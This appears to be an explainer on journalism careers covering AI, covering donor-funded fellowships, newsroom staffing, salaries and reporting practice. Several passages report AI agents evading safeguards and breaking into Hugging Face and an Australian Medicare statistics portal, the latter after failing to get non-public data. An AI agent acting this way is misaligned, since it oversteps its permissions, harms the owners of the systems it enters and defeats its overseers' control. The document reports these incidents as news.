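# Journalism careers covering AI and the donor-funded fellowships that support them

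## What is the AI beat, and why do donors pay for reporting on it?

The AI beat is the regular assignment to report on artificial intelligence, its makers, its effects and the policies that govern it. News organisations have long divided their work into beats, such as the courts, the oil industry or a city's schools. A reporter who stays on a beat for months or years gets to know the people in it and hears things a newcomer would miss. Charitable donors, rather than the outlets, have paid some AI reporters at well-known outlets such as Time, Bloomberg and NBC News. Many of these donors hold strong views about how dangerous AI is.

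### Who does what in a newsroom, and who pays

A reporter finds things out, checks them and writes the story. An editor approves or assigns the idea, questions the evidence, reworks the draft and decides whether it runs. A desk is a group of reporters and editors who cover the same field, such as business, politics or technology. AI stories don't fit neatly into one desk, since a lawsuit over a chatbot could go to the courts reporter and a dispute over a data centre could go to the local desk. When an outside body pays a reporter's salary, the editor's role matters more than usual, because the editor still controls which stories the reporter pursues and what readers see.

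Most beat reporters hold staff jobs, in which a news organisation pays them a salary and its editors and lawyers support their work. Freelancers sell stories one at a time and bear the loss when an investigation produces no story. A fellowship is a fixed-term, paid programme that trains or supports a reporter, usually with money from outside the newsroom. It may include a placement, in which the fellow works in a host newsroom under its editors while the outside funder pays some or all of the cost. The nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs its fellowship this way, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, according to its *Fellowship* page.

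Other fellowships let reporters stay with their current outlets. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting around the world, supports its AI fellows for ten months while they pursue one investigation for an outlet they already work with. For reporters who cannot commit to a fellowship, the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* also offers reporting grants, which pay for a single story or project. An institutional grant goes to a newsroom, team or programme instead of one reporter. For example, Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that in October 2026 Tarbell gave $250,000 to an investigative team at the American public broadcaster NPR. Tarbell is an intermediary that passes donors' money on to reporters and newsrooms.

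### What "AI risk" covers

People use the phrase "AI risk" for harms that differ greatly in scale and timing. Some are already happening, as governments and companies use software to help decide whom to police, whom to hire and who receives welfare. This software may treat some groups unfairly or extend surveillance to people who never agreed to it. People can also misuse AI to produce fake videos or disinformation in bulk. The most severe harm is loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Some researchers think this could cause human extinction.

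A small version of the control problem reached the news in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes the episode as a first wake-up call for many Americans. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

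### The groups with a stake in the coverage

Also in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his posts had drawn 173 million views by the time it was written. News outlets covered AI risk for weeks, and within days the coverage drew complaints from several sides.

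The AI safety movement consists of researchers, organisations and donors who give priority to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and it had wanted such coverage for years. Many of its donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. *The case for journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee wrote in a personal capacity in early 2025, set out the AI safety movement's usual complaint. The employee argued that outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for in-depth reporting, and that reporters lack the time to learn a technical subject. Many outlets, the employee added, dismiss talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as marketing. The piece also cited a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 more part-time.

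A reader objected that scepticism about rapid progress is a legitimate position, not a failing of the press. The employee largely conceded this and revised the complaint, saying that most articles either accept AI companies' claims or reject them entirely, and that few present the best arguments on both sides. The revised complaint is harder to dispute, but the shortage of reporters is less certain, because the estimate is nearly two years old and came from inside an organisation that trains AI reporters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often writes about AI's dangers, said in November 2025 that he never had trouble finding tech reporting to write about and was unsure the field needed more investment, though he added that journalism in general needed to improve. His review appears in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants.

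Accelerationists are technologists and investors who favour fast AI development with few restrictions. Max Tani (2025) summarised their position in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a report for the news site Semafor. They argue that private companies already strike a good balance between safety and the race with China, and that some of the feared outcomes are science fiction. They also accuse the press of passing on alarm without evidence. Three days after Coxon resigned, the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, complained on the podcast *All-In* that the media were calling Coxon a whistleblower although he had revealed nothing new. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". The first objection is fair to put to reporters, since a statement about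 what engineers believe is weak evidence of what AI will do. The claim that the resignation was orchestrated alleges a conspiracy and would need separate proof.

Some conservative media critics have joined in. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused television news of echoing "hysterical fears" in a campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety movement, replied that the backlash was itself a messaging campaign. He collected more than 10,000 posts and traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Because he searched for accounts already pushing the anti-safety message, his sample cannot show how common such ties are among sceptics in general. He also found prominent critics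 with no known link to the industry, and acknowledged that well-funded groups work hard to put AI risk before the public.

AI companies try to influence the reporting about them. Their aims differ, and Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-conscious firm. OpenAI has been more visibly dissatisfied with its coverage, and complained privately to NBC News about who paid one of the network's reporters. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live talk show on technology and business, for more than $100 million, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the staff message that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo praised the show as a place where the daily conversation about AI already happens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* quotes a passage in which she wrote that the company had a duty to help create room for a "real, constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings.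 Simo promised the hosts editorial independence, and Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not expect them to go easier on the company. Columbia Journalism Review nonetheless finds the show's analysis close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want from regulation.

Funders concerned mainly with present harms think catastrophe already gets too much attention. The Ford Foundation paid the Pulitzer Center to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim of turning policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the centre accused large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Lennard (2026) argued similarly during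 the Coxon coverage, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

Lennard and Sacks both distrust the extinction story, but Lennard thinks it serves the executives, while Sacks thinks it serves the people who want to regulate them. The safety movement and the funders focused on present harms have more in common than their language suggests. *The case for journalism on AI* includes among its model stories an investigation by the tech site 404 Media into a platform that generated sexual images of children, which is a present harm. Tarbell's priorities for its institutional grants include lobbying, campaign finance and the effect of AI on jobs.

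### Why newsrooms take outside money

These groups have much more to offer newsrooms because newsrooms cannot easily pay for the reporting themselves. In the United States, 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, according to figures from Northwestern University's journalism school in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5 percent in 2026, while the price of newsprint has risen by nearly 18 percent in a year. Fewer than one American in five pays for news. Newspapers have not made up the difference online, where traffic to local papers' websites has dropped 50 percent, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report*. Keierleber (2026) reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself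 around AI* that executives of the newspaper chain McClatchy told staff in November 2026 that the local journalism behind the 169-year-old company was no longer a viable business.

Most of those figures concern local papers, few of which could spare a reporter for AI. The outlets that take AI fellows are mainly national or specialist, and the evidence about them is more scattered. A former Washington Post employee wrote in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* that the paper laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026. NBC News announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* cites that sequence as a sign of the donors' advantage. The sequence also shows why an editor would accept a fellow, since a newsroom that is cutting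 its own staff can still add a reporter on one of the few subjects where newsrooms want to expand.

Newsrooms had similar arrangements on other subjects well before AI. In 2008 the investigative newsroom ProPublica launched with money from the philanthropists Herbert and Marion Sandler. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy charity, started Kaiser Health News in 2009 and let other outlets republish its stories for free. In 2010 the Guardian opened a website on global development with support from the Gates Foundation, itself one of the largest donors to development programmes. In 2022 the Associated Press announced that five philanthropies would give it more than $8 million over three years for climate reporting. Philanthropies now often back new digital news sites too, though Fortune (2025) notes that these have not appeared fast enough to replace what the industry has lost.

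Reporting grants differ in how much the donor decides in advance. In 2026 the Illinois Press Foundation received $100,000 to start a news service for southern Illinois, where several counties have almost no local reporting. That grant pays for coverage of a region, and the journalists there can decide what matters in it. When a grant is for reporting on health, climate or AI, the donor has chosen the subject, usually because it already works in that field.

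### What donors say they are paying for

*Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the Tarbell Center's appeal to donors, argues that AI companies are gaining political and economic power and that the economics of journalism leave remarkably little money for investigating them. In its mission statement, the center says it wants any transition to more advanced AI to happen in public view, and that it selects people and projects on merit and understanding, not ideology.

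Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Naina Bajekal, the foundation's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, told Tani that its work reflects a belief that AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks. She called this a common-sense view that leaders across the political spectrum share. The foundation's description of an earlier grant for the fellowship, which Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces, gives a narrower purpose, placing the grant in a programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The two accounts are compatible, but a donor who wants the public better informed could judge a fellow's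 career quite differently from one who wants more people working on catastrophic risk.

The Tarbell employee's essay explains why a donor with the second aim would fund reporters. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times article on the race to "god-like AI" reportedly helped build the political will for the British government's AI taskforce. After the news site Vox exposed restrictive non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI, the company changed them. The employee claimed that grantmakers valued one more AI journalist above one more researcher in AI policy or technical safety. The employee also argued that journalism differs from advocacy because it starts from questions, and advised against the career for anyone who only wants to broadcast conclusions.

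Funders concerned with AI's present harms also hope for results, and are if anything more open about it. The MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network are among those that pay for the Pulitzer Center's AI work, and from 2026 every fellow there must write an "impact plan" for getting the findings to communities and policymakers who can use them. AI companies also give to newsrooms. OpenAI has added $10 million in cash and product credits to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Those fellows help newsrooms use AI and do not report on it, but the gift still means that OpenAI supports organisations that cover the company.

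Donor funding may give an editor an AI reporter the newsroom would never have hired, and the reporter's work may well be good. Tani credited Tarbell fellows with newsworthy scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) describes Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement", and Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bajekal says that Coefficient Giving has no involvement in coverage decisions. Even if every donor stays out of those decisions, a newsroom that gets an AI reporter for free but must pay a courts reporter itself will probably publish more stories about AI.

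## How do newsrooms staff their AI coverage?

A newsroom that pays for its own AI reporter has to decide which desk the reporter will join. On a technology desk, the reporter mostly meets people who build and finance AI. On a politics or business desk, sources are more likely to be officials or companies that buy the technology. Some newsrooms have set up separate teams to cover all of these areas, and a few well-known writers have left the desk system to cover AI through their own shows or newsletters.

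### Dedicated teams

Time magazine has built a team of five correspondents who cover AI under one senior editor, according to *Growing TIME's AI Coverage*, a memo it published in August (Time, 2026). The work is divided partly by city. Harry Booth will move to San Francisco in January 2027 to cover the companies that build the most advanced models. Naomi Nix, who covered Meta for the Washington Post, reports from Washington on regulation and the industry's political influence. Andrew Chow also works in Washington. Billy Perrigo covers AI from London. Manisha Ganguly, an investigative reporter known for exposing war crimes using publicly available images and data, joined him in London in November from the Guardian to report on AI and national security. Another journalist contributes from Asia.

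With this many people, Time can cover more than the AI companies themselves. Its reporters have written about the spread of data centres in Arctic Norway, Tennessee and Texas, and about Anthropic's standoff with the Trump administration. The team also has its own newsletter, *In the Loop*, which the editors planned to expand to five days a week by the end of 2026.

A team like this still depends on the companies' cooperation for some of its most prominent work. Time's editors promoted a cover story on OpenAI by citing its "unprecedented access inside the company". The magazine also publishes an annual list of influential people in AI and runs events for the industry's leaders, with a new forum planned for Washington in 2027. An executive who dislikes an investigation can turn down the next interview or invitation. The editors promise accountability as well as access. The team's size should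 help, because Ganguly can investigate a company without needing the interviews a colleague is trying to arrange.

### Technology and business desks

The New York Times has long covered AI companies from its technology desk. Mike Isaac worked there for more than 12 years, moving from start-ups to Uber and Meta and then to AI. Roush (2026), in *NY Times tech reporter Isaac is departing*, reprinted the farewell memo from Isaac's editors, who credited his scoops to deep industry sources and said he passed bits of news to colleagues and helped them finish their stories. Such help matters on a technology desk because a story about AI is often also about chips, social media or start-up finance. A reporter who covered the last boom may already know the investors and managers behind the current one.

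Technology reporters' experience can also narrow their AI coverage. Their best sources work at technology companies, so they are well placed to learn about a boardroom fight or a delayed product, but less likely to hear first from a worker whose employer has replaced part of her job with software.

Smaller newsrooms ask one person to cover a great deal. In early December 2026, Semafor was looking for a technology reporter in San Francisco with a "relentless focus on AI". Applicants should already have senior sources in AI companies, investment firms, the White House and federal agencies, according to Open Assignments' *Technology Reporter*, a notice on a journalism job board. The reporter will also write for newsletters and appear at live events, which leaves less time for months-long investigations. Time, by contrast, assigns AI companies and AI policy to different correspondents in different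 cities.

Some business desks cover AI through the companies that use it. Isabelle Bousquette did this for the Wall Street Journal's CIO Journal, named for chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology. She visited steel mills in Arkansas and a Walmart in New Jersey for her reporting. This kind of coverage compares AI companies' promises with what their customers do, but it reveals less about how the models are built or whether they are safe. Bousquette left the Journal in November 2026 after five years (Roush, 2026, *WSJ reporter Bousquette departing after five years*). A section that relies on one specialist loses that person's contacts when they leave.

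### AI as one subject among many

Other newsrooms treat AI as part of a wider field. The Washington Post has a department called Futures, which covers business and technology alongside health, science, climate and the environment. In September 2026 it advertised for a reporter to cover breaking news and find stories about markets, personal finance, energy, AI, jobs and consumers. The editors wanted someone who enjoys "quickly becoming conversant in unfamiliar topics", according to the notice reprinted in *Washington Post seeks a business and tech GA reporter* (Roush, 2026). GA stands for general assignment, which means the reporter has no fixed beat.

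A generalist covering AI is well placed to connect it with electricity prices or hiring, which affect many more readers than a new model does. But a generalist will struggle to win the trust of engineers inside an AI company, because that takes months of repeated contact. Breaking news makes this harder, since it may pull the reporter onto an unrelated subject such as mortgages.

Opinion desks also combine subjects. In November 2026 the New York Times gave Lauren Kelley, an editor of guest essays, responsibility for health, science, climate and AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces updates on Opinion’s guest essay team*. An editor with that range can recognise when a claim about AI in medicine doesn't fit what doctors know, but she must also weigh every AI essay against essays on three other large subjects.

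AI reporting on politics, labour and defence desks is the hardest to trace. A labour reporter who spends a third of the year on automation keeps the same job title, so the newsroom has no new AI job to announce. Such reporters may understand unions or military purchasing far better than an AI specialist, but they are less likely to notice when a company has exaggerated what its system can do, unless a colleague on the technology desk reads the draft. Time magazine deals with this by putting its policy and national security reporters on the AI team, but few newsrooms have enough people to do the same.

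### Specialist publications

The Information, a subscription publication about the technology business, has the narrowest beat. In September 2026 it advertised for a reporter to cover only OpenAI. The reporter would work in the San Francisco Bay Area with an existing AI reporter and colleagues who cover chips, business software and venture capital. The editors wanted someone who had already broken news and won the trust of senior sources on any beat, but they did not require a background in technology, according to the notice in Roush (2026), *The Information seeks an OpenAI reporter*.

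A reporter who covers one company full-time can find stories that a general reporter would probably never hear about. The Information lists among its scoops OpenAI's internal forecasts of its revenue and losses, and early signs that OpenAI's usual training methods were reaching their limits. The publication focuses mainly on business, but it also reported that some people inside OpenAI had safety concerns about a new model design that makes an AI system harder to monitor.

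VentureBeat, another specialist site, writes for companies that are deciding which AI products to buy. It was hiring an enterprise AI reporter in October 2026, and its editors argued that buyers could not find reliable data on what similar companies had chosen and what they had paid (Roush, 2026, *VentureBeat seeks an enterprise AI reporter*). Such reporting could expose products that don't work as promised. But both publications write mainly for people with a professional interest in the industry, and someone refused a loan by an automated system is unlikely to be a reader or a source. Their best stories reach the wider public mostly when larger outlets follow them up.

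### Shows and newsletters with a single voice

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, and Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, hosted the Times podcast *Hard Fork* until they left to form their own company. In September 2026 they announced *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show about AI that NPR distributes and sells advertising for. Each owns half of the company, and Platformer remains Newton's separate business (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*). The show also has a grant from the Tarbell Center. NPR (2026) said it would bring the show to its member radio stations in early 2027.

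Roose promised "AI realism", which avoids presenting the technology as a path to either utopia or catastrophe. Newton valued NPR's radio audience partly because it includes Washington policymakers. The deal brings NPR two hosts with a following, neither of whom has to become an employee. NPR's chief content officer, Nadine Zylstra, told Flynn and Fischer that she wants more such deals and is open to letting creators keep the rights to their work.

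The show's format favours explanation over investigation. One of its two weekly episodes is for interviews and the other is for news and analysis, so it will often depend on facts that other reporters have found. Its first hires were producers, including one from *Hard Fork*. If the show wants AI executives to appear regularly, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Journalists who write a newsletter inside a large newsroom can keep a personal voice and get more support. In November 2026 the Times's Opinion department hired Jasmine Sun, who had written about AI on Substack, a platform for independent newsletters. She will write a weekly AI newsletter, help shape the paper's editorials on technology and appear on a relaunched *Hard Fork*, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*. Sun was once a product manager at Substack and helped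 research and edit Roose's book on the race to build superhuman AI. Her editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, praised her for following the backlash against data centres well before it became an issue in the midterm elections.

Sun's job differs from Isaac's old one, though both concern Silicon Valley, because opinion writers can argue for a conclusion in a way that news reporters at the same paper cannot. The Times also wanted an editor to direct all of Opinion's AI coverage. According to its June 2026 notice, in Open Assignments' *Editor at Large, Opinion, A.I.*, the editor's job includes commissioning long essays and managing columnists. That editor can find writers who disagree with one another, which is harder to do in a newsletter by one author.

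### How strong is the demand?

There appears to be no systematic count of AI reporters or AI job notices for 2025 or 2026. The closest is an early-2025 estimate of about 20 full-time AI journalists worldwide. Time alone now has five AI correspondents, a quarter of that figure, which suggests that the estimate was too low, the beat has grown a lot since, or both.

Job ads and hiring announcements give a rough picture of demand. Between the end of June and early December 2026, the New York Times, the Washington Post, The Information, VentureBeat and Semafor advertised jobs that at least partly involved AI. From August to November, Time, the New York Times and The Atlantic announced at least seven new writers or reporters who cover AI or the technology industry. This small tally leaves out jobs that newsrooms filled without an announcement, and it comes almost entirely from well-known American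 outlets.

When The Atlantic hired Isaac as a staff writer in October 2026, its editors said they were working to "expand our presence in Silicon Valley". Isaac was due to start in December and stay in the Bay Area, according to Editor and Publisher's *The Atlantic announces Mike Isaac as staff writer*. The magazine had already taken on Roose as a contributing writer, an arrangement that leaves him free to run his show, according to Roush's (2026) *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*.

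Several of these moves involved existing reporters changing jobs and added no one to the beat. Nix came to Time from the Washington Post and Ganguly from the Guardian, while Isaac and Roose both left the New York Times. Each move may leave a gap at the previous employer. In October, less than three weeks after Isaac's departure became public, the Times announced that Cory Weinberg and Grace Kay would join its technology desk, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team*. Counting hiring announcements therefore overstates the beat's growth, although the competition for established reporters suggests that editors consider them hard to replace.

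The Times has had particular trouble keeping its audio and video staff. Korach (2026) reported in *The Times' Talent Trap* that some had left for better-paid work and that the newspaper's leaders had tried to win back one of its stars. A reporter with a loyal audience can now choose between a salary and their own business, and several have built such an audience by covering AI. Very few people have that choice, and a reporter who breaks important stories but has no public following still needs a newsroom to pay for the work.

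There is less evidence from outside the United States, and too few hiring announcements to say whether British or European newsrooms are hiring as fast as American ones. Two of Time's five correspondents work in London, but Time is an American magazine. In October 2026, the European broadcaster Euronews hired Jonathan Benton to cover technology, according to Roush's trade site, Talking Biz News.

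### Did layoffs spare technology desks?

On February 4, 2026, the Washington Post laid off a third of its staff and closed its sports section and several foreign bureaus (Bauder, *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post*, 2026). The newsroom lost nearly half its journalists, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026).

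The Washington Post group that covered technology, science, health and business shrank from 80 people to 33, a loss of 59 percent. *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most* includes this count, which comes from Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at the Post. The technology desk lost 14 people, including reporters who covered AI. Harwell's figures combine four subjects, so they don't show exactly how technology fared against health or business. Together, the four subjects lost a larger share of their staff than the newsroom as a whole.

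Some of the journalists laid off by the Washington Post had years of experience that would be useful on the AI beat. Nitasha Tiku had written about Silicon Valley's leaders and the people affected by their power (Roush, 2026, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*). Joseph Menn covered hacking, surveillance and disinformation and had spent a decade at Reuters (Roush, 2026, *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*). Columbia Journalism Review also named Caroline O'Donovan among those leaving. She covered Amazon, which was founded by the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos. Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who was also laid off, started a Substack (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs*).

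Seven months later the Post advertised its general business and technology job. Its editors evidently still wanted AI stories, but the job went to a generalist with half a dozen other subjects to cover. A newsroom can keep publishing about AI after losing the people who knew the companies best, and readers may not notice the loss until an important story depends on a source inside one of those companies.

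*Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Future, the British publisher of TechRadar and Tom's Guide, also proposed cutting 45 editorial jobs at its consumer technology titles in 2026 while creating 15 new ones. These titles mainly review products, so the cuts probably hurt shopping advice more than investigations of AI companies. Journalists at Sherwood News, which belongs to the trading app Robinhood, lost their jobs as the company concentrated on newsletters and content for its app.

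General newsrooms were shrinking too. Tobitt recorded 60 editorial job losses at the Associated Press and a BBC plan to cut about 2,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, although the number in BBC News was still unknown in June. In August BuzzFeed cut 35 percent of its staff, and the national desk at its news site HuffPost went from seven reporters to three (Katz, 2026, *BuzzFeed Layoffs Cut HuffPost National Desk to 3 Reporters*). A desk with three reporters can hardly spare one for months to learn about AI.

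Whether the losses are speeding up depends on the count. Tobitt's publication, the British trade title Press Gazette, found about 6,000 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. By that count, cuts fell about 11 percent in 2025. Yet the communications company Cision reported that job cuts across radio, television, newspapers and digital media rose 18 percent that year, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*. Press Gazette tracks journalists' jobs, while the Cision figure may include other media workers. Press Gazette's totals are also minimums, because it can count only cuts that become public. Neither source counts AI or technology reporters separately.

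### What staff reporters earn

New York, California and the District of Columbia require employers to include pay ranges in job notices, which makes American salaries much easier to compare than British ones. Open Assignments and Roush list pay ranges for three jobs that involve AI. For comparison, Open Assignments also lists a courts and crime reporter (*Reporter, California Post*) and television reporters in San Francisco and New York (titled *Reporter*).

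| Job | City | Experience required | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, business and technology reporter | Washington | Record of strong reporting | $90,000–$140,000 |
| Semafor, technology reporter with an AI focus | San Francisco | 5 years or more | $120,000–$175,000 |
| New York Times, AI editor in Opinion | New York | 8 years or more as a senior editor | $160,000–$180,000 |
| New York Post, courts and crime reporter | San Francisco | Several years | $90,000–$125,000 |
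| CBS station, television reporter | San Francisco | 4 years or more | $135,000–$145,000 |
| CBS station, television reporter | New York | 10 years or more | $150,000–$185,000 |

In San Francisco, Semafor's AI reporter could earn $50,000 more than the New York Post's courts reporter. AI doesn't account for all of that difference, because Semafor wants somebody who already knows executives and investors. The CBS station in the same city offers a higher starting salary than Semafor and asks for less experience. In New York, a television reporter with ten years' experience could earn slightly more than the Times's AI editor, although the Times may add a bonus or company shares. Seniority and the type of employer seem to affect pay at least as much as knowledge of AI.

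The Washington Post's salary range starts at $90,000, the same as the New York Post's, even though the reporter must cover AI along with business and technology. The notice doesn't require a minimum number of years of experience, which may explain the lower starting point. The table lists only one AI-related job in each city, so the effect of location on pay can't be separated from the effects of employer or level of responsibility.

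None of these jobs is meant for a beginner, so an early-career reporter should expect lower pay. Fellows receive stipends set by outside programmes. Union contracts can raise minimum pay, and the CBS station in San Francisco requires its reporters to join SAG-AFTRA, the union for performers and broadcasters. But these contracts generally set minimums by job title and experience, not by subject, so a reporter who moves from covering courts to covering AI isn't automatically entitled to a raise.

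Britain has no comparable set of published salaries for AI reporters. Time's memo didn't list pay for its London correspondents, and converting an American range into pounds would be misleading because the two countries differ in health insurance, taxes and typical pay for journalists. A reporter considering a London job would need to get the salary from the employer.

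## What does reporting on AI risk involve, and what must a reporter know?

AI companies hold most of the evidence that reporters on the AI beat need. A reporter who covers a city council can read the budget and sit in on meetings, but training data, internal test results and logs of what an AI system did are private, and freedom of information laws generally cover governments, not companies. Much of the work is therefore persuading people to share that evidence, or finding evidence the companies don't control.

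### Finding a story and getting people to talk

The easiest AI stories to find are those that companies announce. In a 2018 study, nearly 60 percent of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor cited in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, says outlets rarely check later whether AI products worked as described. A reporter could find a good story by phoning a product's customers a year after its launch.

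Some evidence is public. The Brazilian outlet Núcleo, with support from the Pulitzer Center, reported on Instagram profiles that carried AI-made images of child sexual exploitation, and Meta then removed 14 of them. Court filings, government contracts and lobbying records are also public, but this kind of work can be slow. Another investigation the center supported, into the dating company Match Group, took 18 months.

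For other stories the reporter needs an inside source, such as an engineer, a contractor or a civil servant who deals with the companies. The reporter and the source should agree on terms before the interview. "On the record" means the reporter can quote and name the source. "On background" usually means the reporter can use the information without naming the source, and "off the record" means the reporter can't publish it.

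Many AI company employees have signed confidentiality agreements, so a source may risk being sued as well as fired. A careful reporter asks what the source has signed, avoids contacting them on a work phone or account, and looks for a document or a second witness so that the story doesn't depend on one employee.

A company can refuse a reporter interviews and stop inviting them to its pre-launch briefings, which it gives on condition that reporters publish nothing until a set time. Reporters can carry on working without that access if they have sources among former staff, customers, rivals and regulators, rather than getting all their scoops from the company's press office.

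### Reading papers and system cards

AI research papers often appear online before other scientists have reviewed them. A reporter with little time will usually learn more from the sections on method and limitations than from the summary at the top, which presents the result at its strongest.

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a safety report describing the tests its staff ran and the risks they found. To interpret a 30 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, for example, a reporter must know how hard people find the tasks, how many attempts the model had and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. The company's safety policy may specify what result would count as dangerous. The previous model's card can show whether the company has since changed or dropped a test.

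AI companies write their own system cards and decide what goes into them. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the company usually decides how much time and access they get. A system card is good evidence of what a company knew at release, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Outside experts, the right of reply and corrections

Many of the people best able to check a technical claim work for AI companies. Others take grants from those companies or from donors in the AI safety movement, and some own shares. A reporter should ask sources about these ties and disclose them to readers, though the ties don't make a source wrong. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the head of research at Manifold Security, who warned that organisations can't see what their AI agents are doing without "dedicated runtime monitoring". He may well be right, but readers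 would want to know whether his company sells such monitoring.

Reporters on a deadline can also use comments that someone else has gathered. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the Science Media Centre published *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, a set of expert reactions for journalists to quote. Such collections save hours, but every newsroom gets the same quotes, and the reporter hasn't asked any of the questions.

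Claims about severe risks are harder to check, because no experiment today can show whether a future system will escape human control. Experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how fast AI will improve and whether training can give a system lasting goals of its own. Asking each expert what evidence would change their mind is more useful than counting experts on each side, which won't settle the disagreement. It also helps to keep their forecasts separate from verifiable events.

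Before publication, the reporter sends the company each specific claim and allows reasonable time for an answer. The company may reply with a fact that changes the story, or carefully deny something the reporter never alleged. The editor then asks how the reporter knows each statement in the draft is true, and a lawyer may read the riskiest passages. If an error still gets through, the outlet should correct it and tell readers what was wrong.

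### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its AI agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal lets anyone download totals for things like prescriptions and immunisations. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the system card for a released product might not have prepared a reporter for what it did.

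| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the security flaw |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
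| September 29 | OpenAI apologises |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |
| November 23 | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts |

On September 24 a reporter had to choose between conflicting accounts. Albanese called the incident a hack and said the agent had reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's statement mentioned only "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Richard Marles, the acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, called the impact "relatively minor" and said nobody had compromised the system in any way, as Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported.

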